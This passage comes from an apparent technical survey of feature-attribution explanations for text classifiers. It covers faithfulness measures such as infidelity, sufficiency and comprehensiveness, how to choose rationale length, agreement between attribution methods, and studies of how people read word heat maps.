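| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Scores that minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, but random guessing would give 50%, so only the last heat map clearly helped. Yeh and colleagues had computed its scores by deleting the left or right half of the input, the same distinction that participants had to make. The study therefore shows that a heat map works well when its scores measure what the reader needs to know, but it is weak evidence that lower infidelity helps in general.

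Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input changes slightly. A map that never changes has a perfect sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity is not enough by itself. But the two measures can improve together. On images of handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input lowered sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

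### Does the size of the scores count?

Infidelity compares scores with changes in the output, so multiplying every score by ten makes the result much worse even though the scaled heat map looks the same. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses a version, also due to Yeh and colleagues, that first multiplies each method's scores by the constant that fits best:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\bigl[I^{\top}\phi\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_I\bigl[(I^{\top}\phi)^2\bigr]}$$

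In the test with four equally likely deletions, $\beta$ is 0.6 for leave-one-out and 1.2 for Shapley values. After this adjustment, both have an error of 1.05, so Shapley values no longer do better. The adjusted test is better suited to a scaled heat map, which shows readers only the relative sizes of the scores. The original test suits a display that also prints the scores and presents them as changes in the logit.

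*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) uses "infidelity" for a different measure, the percentage of tokens that a program must replace, starting with the highest-scoring, before the predicted class changes. This measure depends only on the ranking of the tokens, so it cannot test the distances between scores either.

### When the measures disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The paper constructs a model with four inputs, each present or absent, that outputs 20 when all are present. The table shows three sets of scores for the same prediction. Infidelity is calculated by deleting one input at a time, and the other two measures use the two highest-scoring inputs.

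| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of scores is best on one measure. Deleting input 1 lowers the output by 12, more than deleting any other input, yet inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Adding an input never lowers this model's output, so the measures can conflict even when no input cancels another in the way "not" cancels "bad". The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but it does not show how often they occur with trained text classifiers.

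An explanation may score poorly on an erasure measure because of the model it explains. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses small invented models to show that the best attainable sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the model. Both get worse as a model relies on more features, even when the attribution scores are exactly right.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, which nobody can judge without a definite claim, and they do not try to identify one correct measure. An evaluator might take a rationale to mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Attribution scores might be meant to predict how the output will change, to rank the words, or only to select some of them. The evaluator must state the intended claim, then choose which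 altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure defines a different quantity, rather than imperfectly estimating the same one. In their example, the measures disagree even though every value is exact. All eight criteria they analyse judge explanations by the model's outputs, but they recognise a different conception of faithfulness, in which an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation.

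For the example sentence, a heat map of leave-one-out scores is right if readers take each word's colour to mean how far the logit would fall without that word. A heat map of Shapley values is right if they take the colour to mean the word's share of the total logit, averaged over all orders of adding the words. "Bad" is green in one and red in the other, so readers need to know which meaning applies.

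Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to US credit-denial notices, which involve credit models rather than text classifiers. Creditors must give denied applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues fix the number of reasons, which makes a notice similar to a top-k rationale. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Each of the interacting factors gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either interacting factor would help the applicant more. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this,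 but it would give no weight to either of two problems when each is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting just one changes nothing. The regulations require accurate reasons but do not specify how to treat such joint effects, so a creditor has to justify the ranking by the purpose of the notice.

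## How many words to show, and where a span should end

Attribution scores rank the words of a text but do not determine how many belong in a rationale. Even when the scores are right, a poorly chosen rationale length k can leave out words the classifier uses or include words it doesn't. For example, the invented classifier uses three words in "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely". The leave-one-out rationale omits one of them, "bad", when k is 2 and includes an irrelevant word when k is 4.

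### Four ways to set k

The simplest option is to show the same number of words for every text. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the top features the most critical part of an explanation. They typically looked at the top five to ten. But a fixed number doesn't account for gaps between scores. If the three highest scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10, showing one word leaves out another that is almost as important, and showing three includes one that hardly matters.

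A percentage adapts to the length of the text. At 10%, a 20-word sentence gets two words and an 800-word review gets 80. This assumes that the evidence grows in proportion to the text, although a reviewer may state the verdict only once in a long review. Krishna and colleagues combined the two approaches for news articles by taking a quarter of the average length, which came to 11 words, and using that number for every text. The rationale for an 11-word text would therefore be the whole text.

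Another option is to show as many words as people marked on average. Mihaila calculated this average from each dataset's training texts and got 3 for film-review sentences, 9 for posts labelled for hate speech and 15 for the grammar dataset CoLA. This method requires annotations, and the average reflects how much people marked rather than how much the classifier used. If the classifier relies on a single word in a post, eight of the nine words shown are irrelevant to its prediction.

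With a score threshold, the number of words shown depends on the scores, but a threshold that suits short texts can fail on long ones. If a method's scores always add up to 1, they average 0.1 in a ten-word sentence and 0.01 in a hundred-word review. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) raise this objection to an earlier study that selected every token with a score above 0.1.

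Chrysostomou and Aletras's erasure search avoids these fixed rules, but it has to run the classifier many extra times. Kamp and colleagues looked for a rule that needs only the scores, and judged it largely by whether different attribution methods then selected the same words.

### Why longer selections agree more

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared whole rankings of tokens using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.15 between LIME and Integrated Gradients, and only 0.09 between two implementations of SHAP. The two SHAP implementations therefore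 put about 54% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

How closely Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree also depends on the model. On film-review sentences, their correlation was 0.87 for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, but 0.05 for DistilBERT.

A correlation over the whole text gives as much weight to the order of unimportant words as to the order of important ones. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, the heat maps highlight roughly the same words, yet the average correlation is 0.01. Comparing only the top k words avoids this, but it makes the result depend on k. Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of top words that two methods have in common:

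$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of k words. If both methods chose words at random from a text of $n$ words, the expected value would be $k/n$. With k = 11, that is 0.25 for a 44-word text, 0.5 for a 22-word text and 1 for an 11-word text. Once k exceeds half the text, some overlap is unavoidable. Two selections of eight words out of ten must share at least six.

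Kamp and colleagues use a measure called agreement@k, which works for any number of methods. The relevance $r(w)$ of a token is the share of methods that select it, and agreement is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selects:

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\left|\{w : r(w) > 0\}\right|}$$

Words that no method selects therefore don't count towards agreement. For two methods, agreement ranges from 0.5 if they select no tokens in common to 1 if they select the same tokens. In the example sentence, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both select "not" and "lovely" when k is 2, so agreement is 1. When k is 3, leave-one-out adds "bad" and Shapley values add one of the words with a score of zero. The four selected words then have relevances of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so agreement is 0.75.

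This measure also rises by chance. Two random selections of the same length have an agreement of about

$$\frac{1}{2 - k/n}$$

For a 24-token text, that is 0.55 when k is 4, 0.67 when k is 12 and 1 when k is 24. If a study reports agreement without a baseline for the same length, its results may therefore reflect k more than the methods.

### Selecting peaks

Kamp and colleagues borrowed their rule from event detection in time series. They treat the scores as a sequence running along the text and select every local peak that is above the average score:

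$$a_i > a_{i-1}, \qquad a_i > a_{i+1}, \qquad a_i > \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of token $i$, and k is the number of peaks. The rule can skip a high-scoring token beside a higher one and keep a lower-scoring token that stands out from its neighbours, so the result is not always a top-k rationale. In one of the paper's examples, the rule selects two tokens outside the top seven.

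The leave-one-out scores for the example sentence (3 for "not", 1 for "bad", 2 for "lovely") have a mean of 0.6. "Not" is a peak. "Bad" is above the mean, but the rule drops it because "not" beside it scores higher. "Lovely" is the last word, so it counts as a peak if the rule compares it with its only neighbour. The rationale is again "not lovely". A plain threshold at the mean would keep all three words. The peak rule assumes that neighbouring high scores repeat the same signal, which is wrong for a phrase like "not bad", whose meaning depends on both words.

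Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT with ten random seeds on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words that explained each label. They analysed the model whose scores differed least from the others'. Its F1 was 0.89. The texts average 21 tokens, and annotators marked about four per text, with a standard deviation of three.

The comparison covered six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP (which estimates Shapley values for groups of tokens), and both gradients and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input. The usual formula for Integrated Gradients includes this multiplication.

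With fixed lengths, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially for small k. Pairs that included gradient times input or plain Integrated Gradients agreed least. Krishna and colleagues had instead found more agreement among gradient-based methods, but they tested an LSTM on news articles.

The peak rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for plain Integrated Gradients. It mainly helped the two methods that had agreed least. For gradient times input, it raised mean agreement by 0.10 compared with a fixed length of k = 1, but by only 0.02 compared with k = 4, the human average, and not at all compared with lengths above k = 5. For plain Integrated Gradients, the gain never exceeded 0.04.

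Chance could account for most of the largest gain in agreement. The peak rule selected about seven tokens for gradient times input and between four and eight for the other methods. In a 21-token text, if each method selected that many tokens at random instead of one, agreement would rise from about 0.52 to 0.59. The rule's practical advantage is that it needs no annotations and still selects lengths in the same range as those people choose.

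### Tokens and phrases

Two methods may also disagree because they pick different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using the same kind of model, data and methods. With k = 4, punctuation made up about 10% of the selected tokens for gradient times input and both versions of Integrated Gradients. Most texts consist of two sentences that each end in a full stop, so Kamp and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the classifier used punctuation to tell the labels apart. They suggest that these methods may find roughly where the evidence is but not the exact word.

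Noun phrases show a similar pattern. The researchers looked at 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", in which both plain gradients and gradient times input had selected at least one word. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in nearly half of those, gradient times input selected the determiner. A token-by-token comparison often counts this as complete disagreement, although both methods selected part of the same phrase.

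To compare phrases, Kamp and colleagues used a program called a chunker to split each text into short phrases that do not overlap. The average text had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases, counting each punctuation mark as a phrase. A method counted as selecting a phrase if it selected at least one token in it. Under the peak rule, average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases.

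Kamp and colleagues compare these figures with random baselines of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. Phrases seem to have the larger advantage over chance, at 0.12 compared with 0.07 for tokens, but the baselines assume four selected tokens per text and the peak rule selects more. For plain Integrated Gradients, the peak rule raises the number of selected phrases from 3.7 to 6.9.

Their other baseline corrects for this. They shuffled each method's scores within the text, applied the peak rule again and measured how well the original selection agreed with the shuffled one. The table shows the results, along with the lowest and highest agreement between each method and the other five.

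| Method | Average tokens selected | Tokens: shuffled baseline | Tokens: other methods | Phrases: shuffled baseline | Phrases: other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64–0.82 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Plain gradients | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.69 |
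| Integrated Gradients, plain | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.69 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66–0.70 |

The shuffled baselines average 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so agreement between methods is about 0.03 above chance in both cases. Agreement looks higher for phrases mostly because hitting one of 15 phrases by chance is easier than hitting one of 24 tokens.

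Plain Integrated Gradients agrees less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores. Even its average of 7.3 peaks is close to what noise would produce. If scores are independent and symmetrically distributed, a token away from the ends is above the mean and higher than both neighbours with probability

$$\int_{1/2}^{1} u^2\,du = \frac{7}{24}$$

where $u$ is the token's position among all possible scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In a 24-token text, that makes about seven peaks, counting those at the ends. This does not prove that the scores are noise, but it makes the length a poor sign of how many words mattered.

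Kamp and colleagues tried several other cutoffs and recommend the mean of the positive scores alone. This cutoff reduces the average length to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, close to the human average, and no method then falls below its shuffled baseline. For four of the six methods, however, the lowest agreement on tokens only equals the baseline.

The new cutoff works badly on the example sentence. Leave-one-out and Shapley values agreed perfectly under the original peak rule, but now they select no word in common. The positive leave-one-out scores average 2, so only "not" exceeds the cutoff. The positive Shapley values average 1.75, so only "lovely" does.

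### Agreement is not faithfulness

Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that agreement between methods can be indirect evidence of faithfulness. A scientific finding is more credible if different procedures reproduce it, so they reason that a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. They therefore speculate that gradient times input and plain Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study.

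The argument holds only if the methods could fail independently. LIME and Partition SHAP, which agree with each other most, both score words by hiding parts of the text, so unfamiliar input can mislead both in the same way. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may agree because of how they work, and that it is hard to assemble a representative set of methods.

Disagreement does not prove a fault either. Sarpong and Commey point out that we should not expect methods to agree when they compute different quantities. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the text into the same units. The next steps are to compare their baselines and their ways of representing absent words, and then to measure the error in each approximation. A researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Even then, both methods may be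 right, as with the opposite signs for "bad" in the example sentence.

Neely and colleagues object that using agreement as a test assumes a single ideal ranking of the words. They recommend trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit their intuitions for the task, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. In 86% of responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners either resolved disagreements between methods with arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

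### Searching for fragments directly

To avoid the limits of a single span of fixed length, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, let the search determine the number of fragments and their boundaries. Their method, MaRC, leaves the classifier unchanged and gives each word a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. It mixes the word's embedding $x_i$ with that of an uninformative padding token, $b_i$:

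$$\tilde{x}_i = \lambda_i x_i + (1-\lambda_i)b_i \qquad \tilde{x}^c_i = (1-\lambda_i)x_i + \lambda_i b_i$$

The first text, $\tilde{x}$, keeps the rationale, and the second, $\tilde{x}^c$, keeps everything else. MaRC adjusts the mask to minimise

$$-\log p_c(\tilde{x}) + \log p_c(\tilde{x}^c) + \alpha_\lambda\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i\Bigr)^2 - \frac{\alpha_\sigma}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

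where $p_c$ is the probability of the class being explained. The first term rewards a rationale that supports the class by itself, and the second penalises leaving evidence for the class outside it. The third penalises long rationales. The last encourages connected fragments by rewarding large values of $\sigma_i$, which sets how far each word influences the mask values around it:

$$\lambda_j = \text{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Bigr)$$

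A high weight $w_i$ raises the mask value of word $i$ and its neighbours. A large $\sigma_i$ spreads this effect over a whole passage, while a small one lets the mask change sharply between adjacent words, so that span boundaries can match the evidence where a smooth mask would do worse.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier that was 96.5% accurate. Annotators had marked an average of 31.4% of the words in the test reviews. To turn scores into a rationale, the researchers predicted the best percentage of words to select from each review, based on the share of words scoring above 0.1. They fitted this prediction to the human rationales of the other reviews and did the same for every method they compared.

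The table includes two measures of agreement with people. Word F1 compares individual words. Span F1 counts a marked passage as found only if the words it shares with a selected passage make up more than half of all the words in the two passages combined. The erasure measures are averages over lengths from 5% to 95% of the text.

| Method | Word F1 | Span F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
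|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Masking five tokens at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without the reward for large σ | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| MaRC without the penalty on evidence outside the rationale | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |

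MaRC matches human passages best, but with a span F1 of 0.163 it still misses most of them. Shapley values are clearly better on both erasure measures. Removing the reward for large σ nearly halves span F1 but slightly raises comprehensiveness, so favouring connected text makes the rationale look more like a person's without improving that measure of faithfulness. The researchers also chose MaRC's settings by how coherent its explanations looked, which favours plausibility.

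The other methods select their highest-scoring words wherever they occur in the text, so the experiment does not show whether MaRC would beat the best contiguous span chosen from those methods' scores. The closest comparison is with masking five tokens at a time, which produces smoother scores than masking single words and has the highest span F1 of the methods other than MaRC.

In the example sentence, MaRC's objective favours leaving "bad" out, as comprehensiveness does. The first two terms add up to −2.00 if the mask keeps only "not" and "lovely", and to −0.64, which is worse, if it also keeps "bad". Only the preference for connected fragments could bring "bad" into the rationale. MaRC is also slow because it repeats the optimisation for every text, and a rationale from BERT can take two to three minutes.

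## How people read coloured words

Readers can misjudge what a heat map shows even when the scores and the cutoff are right. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, collecting 7,500 ratings from 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with words shaded a deeper red for higher scores. For one word in each sentence, the worker rated how important it had been to a sentiment classifier, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

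### Separating colour from other influences

A program assigned the scores at random, without a classifier, and generated new ones for every participant. With real scores, a word like "terrible" would usually be dark red, so a high rating could come from either its colour or its meaning. Random scores remove the link between colour and meaning and cover all the shades evenly. They also give a deep red to tokens that seem irrelevant, such as full stops, which a real classifier may also rely on.

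There is no correct rating for a given shade, since nobody can prove that a medium red means 4. Schuff and colleagues therefore asked whether anything besides colour helped to predict the ratings. They fitted an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, which in simplified form is

$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_j + c_j \cdot \text{colour}$$

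Here $\eta$ is the importance that participant $j$ perceives, on a continuous scale that researchers can't observe directly. "Ordinal" means that six thresholds divide this scale into the seven ratings. The thresholds were about two units apart, so raising $\eta$ by two units raises the rating by about one point. "Additive" means that each factor contributes its own curve. "Mixed" refers to the last two terms, which allow for participants who give high ratings in general ($b_j$) or respond strongly to colour ($c_j$). The full model also allows for differences between sentences and for interactions between factors. If readers responded only to colour, every curve except the first would be flat.

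### What changed the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect, but five other factors also changed the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings. A word also received a lower rating when the words around it were darker, even if its own shade was the same, which suggests that people judge colours against each other. One participant saw four shades of red in "Absolutely amazing job !" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest.

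Strongly positive and strongly negative words received higher ratings than nearly neutral ones. Participants seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words would matter to them. One gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. The participant may have misread the colour, or may have seen the red and doubted the explanation, and the ratings do not show which.

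The fifth factor was the order of viewing. Ratings rose steadily over the 150 sentences, perhaps because participants held back high ratings at first in case they needed them later.

Sentence length and viewing order shift all the words in a sentence more or less together, so they matter less to someone comparing words within one heat map. Word length and sentiment vary from word to word, so they can change which word seems most important. In "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely", "not" has a higher leave-one-out score than "lovely", but "lovely" is longer and clearly positive, so readers would probably see a smaller gap than the scores show. However, participants saw only shades of red, and they may read maps with separate colours for support and opposition differently.

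### Fact-checking in German

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. The scores were again random, but the AI system's supposed task was now fact-checking. Word length, sentence length and viewing order again affected the ratings, but the shades of the other words had no significant effect this time. The effect of word length levelled off at about 15 characters, possibly because German words are longer, and the effect of order levelled off about halfway through the experiment. The researchers did not test sentiment.

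Three new factors affected the ratings: a word's position in the sentence, its capitalisation and its grammatical role. Words in full capitals scored 1.91 units higher on the underlying scale than lower-case words, or roughly one rating point, though with a standard error of 0.96. An initial capital added 0.41 units, about a quarter of a point. Time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 units above punctuation, and numbers 1.39. Dates and numbers are natural to check in a factual claim, so participants may again have relied on their own idea of the task. The language and the task changed together, so the experiment can't show which produced the new effects.

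### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adjusts the colours to cancel the expected errors. It uses the model fitted to the first English study to predict how important each word will seem, and compares this with a reference:

$$b_i = u(\text{displayed colour}_i,\ \text{word and sentence}_i) - u(\text{original score}_i,\ \text{reference context})$$

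Here $u$ is the predicted importance, averaged over the earlier participants and sentences. The program makes a word paler if $b_i$ is positive, because readers will probably overrate it, and darker if $b_i$ is negative. Changing one word's colour changes how the others compare with it, so the program goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller changes each time. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", it makes "thanks" paler and everything else darker.

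In the published examples, this correction removes between 76% and 100% of the predicted bias, but the same model both predicts the bias and guides the correction. The reference context also has a word length of 24.6 characters, which is odd because the researchers had excluded words of 20 or more characters before fitting the model.

The second remedy replaces the colours with a bar chart. Every word gets the same drawing area, whatever its length, and each bar has a visible minimum and maximum.

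The researchers tested both remedies with 60 new participants and collected 9,000 ratings. Each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heat maps, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. This time the scores came from Integrated Gradients applied to a real sentiment classifier. The table shows which factors, apart from the score itself, had a statistically significant effect in each study.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | Integrated Gradients, heat map | Integrated Gradients, corrected colours | Integrated Gradients, bars |
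|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Order of viewing | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Score relative to other words | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in sentence | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
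| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length was the only factor that affected how people read ordinary heat maps in all three studies. Showing scores as bars instead of colours removed this effect. With corrected colours, word length still had an effect, but the pattern was different. Neither change removed the influence of other words' scores, although Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to reduce it.

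Their claim that colour correction removed the effect of viewing order is weaker. Order had no significant effect with corrected colours (p = 0.64), but it had none with the ordinary heat map in the same study either (p = 0.26). With corrected colours, sentence length, sentiment and capital letters also had significant effects that they did not have with the ordinary heat map. The researchers may have overcorrected, since they calculated the correction from other people's responses to random scores. Corrected colours raised ratings by roughly 0.7 points, and bars lowered them by about 0.4.

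Bars may also be unpopular. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each, with attention weights shown as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words. On systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlighted words 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Bars also caused the most frustration, 49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text. The study measured opinions, not how accurately the experts read the weights, so it does not contradict the finding on word length. The experts rated the classifier's predicted probability much more useful than any of the displays, with averages above 4.

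### A word's neighbours change how it looks

Readers take in neighbouring words together, so if a heat map colours "New" dark red and "York" pale red, they may see one important phrase. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether this changes how people rate a single word such as "York". They used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking system. One group of 64 people saw random scores, and another 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

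The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. They added four curved surfaces to the statistical model, one each for left and right neighbours inside and outside a phrase. Each surface shows how the rating depends on the word's own colour and on the difference between its colour and its neighbour's.

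With random scores, ratings of a medium-shaded word shifted towards the colour of its left neighbour if both were in the same phrase. For example, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a darker one. A right neighbour in the same phrase had no significant effect. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people process a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other, in line with psychological research on how context affects judgements.

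The results with SHAP scores do not fit this pattern well. Only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect. They pulled ratings towards their own colour when the rated word was pale and pushed ratings away when the rated word had a medium shade. The researchers suspect that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related, while random scores are independent. The SHAP group was also smaller, and two of the three significant results with random scores were only just below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). The two experiments therefore give stronger support to the general claim that neighbours affect ratings than to any rule about left and right.

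Word length affected ratings in both experiments, which means it did so in all five experiments with ordinary heat maps across the two papers. Viewing order affected ratings in four of the five. Jacovi and colleagues also report an effect of capital letters in both experiments, but their table gives a p-value of 0.71 for the SHAP group.

When each word is coloured separately, readers therefore have to separate words that they normally read together. In the example sentence, leave-one-out scores make "not" dark and "bad" pale. If readers treat "not bad" as a phrase, they may overrate "bad" because the word to its left is darker. Colouring the whole phrase as a single block, as SHAP's text plot sometimes does, removes this contrast. But a block covers a larger area than a word, so the bias towards longer words could return as a bias towards longer phrases, though neither paper tests this.

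### Do plain highlights avoid these errors?

A top-k or contiguous rationale without shading should prevent errors about relative shade, because readers have no pale and dark words to compare. Neither Schuff and colleagues nor Jacovi and colleagues tested plain highlights, though. A longer word would still have a larger coloured area, and readers might still discount a highlighted full stop. Plain highlights also hide differences in score, so with k = 3, "not", "lovely" and "bad" would look equally important.

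Readers must also decide what a highlight means. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes two readings. Readers may take the highlight as a summary, which was selected before the decision and contains all the information behind it. They may also take it as evidence, which was selected after the decision and supports it, though other words may have mattered too.

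Reading the coloured words as evidence suits post-hoc rationales, because the classifier predicts from the whole text before a program selects any words. Someone who reads "not lovely" as a summary of the example sentence would wrongly conclude that "bad" did not affect the prediction.

A highlight should at least lead the classifier to the same prediction as the full text, but cutting a heat map down to a highlight does not guarantee this. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose a procedure called predict-select-verify. The classifier predicts from the full text, a selector chooses a highlight, and the classifier runs again on the highlighted words alone. The highlight is acceptable only if the prediction stays the same. For the shorter review "the acting is not bad", this check would reject the Shapley span "is not", which leaves the classifier undecided. The check does not test how people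 read the highlight, so for the full example it would accept "not lovely", although a person would read those words as negative.

Select-then-predict models seem to suit the summary reading, but their selections can reflect a decision already made from the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed by the film's short length. The extractor treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review but passes on only "disappointed". A reader who sees only that word selected would think the model had made an innocent mistake, and would miss the prejudice behind it.

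To test whether selections can carry such hidden information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict these systems' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On AGNews, where chance is 25%, it was right 35% of the time for FRESH and 41% for the system of Lei and colleagues. On SST, it was right 52% of the time for FRESH, barely above chance (50%). As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the systems used the positions. Informative words may tend to appear in different places in different kinds of news.

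Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest using highlights for a narrower purpose, to show why the classifier chose one class rather than another. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, but chose "business" when the headline was removed. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the answer. The reader then knows what the highlighted words did and does not have to guess whether they are a summary or evidence.

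### Predicting what the classifier will do

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's output. No published study appears to compare top words, spans and heat maps directly on this task. In the FRESH reader study, workers guessed the text's label, not the output of an existing classifier.

Experiments on explanations in general give little reason to expect large gains. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested five methods on text and tabular data. They found clear improvements only from LIME on tabular data and from a prototype-based method when people predicted the output for altered inputs. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them, which is a reason for caution about the medical experts' preference for background colour. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues gave each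 crowdworker 60 film reviews, 40 with explanations, and asked them to predict the classifier's output on the other 20. The explanations did not definitively help. The researchers suspect that a few fixed examples are not enough to learn how a classifier behaves, and suggest letting people try their own inputs.

Studies that compare words with longer passages have used models in place of readers. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained one model to reproduce another's predictions with the help of single words, pairs of words or pairs of spans. They kept the number of distinct words equal, and pairs of spans helped most. But each pair links two parts of an input, such as a claim and its evidence, so it conveys a relationship that a single contiguous rationale does not.

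Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked a language model to predict how three question-answering models would answer a second question about the same passage. An explanation naming the most important sentence raised exact matches by an average of 13.8 percentage points, while naming the most important word lowered them by 0.3. Part of this gap must come from length, because a sentence contains far more of the passage than a word does. But naming the word as well as the sentence reduced the gain to 8.6 points, so the extra detail seems to have distracted the predictor. It is unknown whether the extra detail would also distract people.

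## Looking for a planted shortcut

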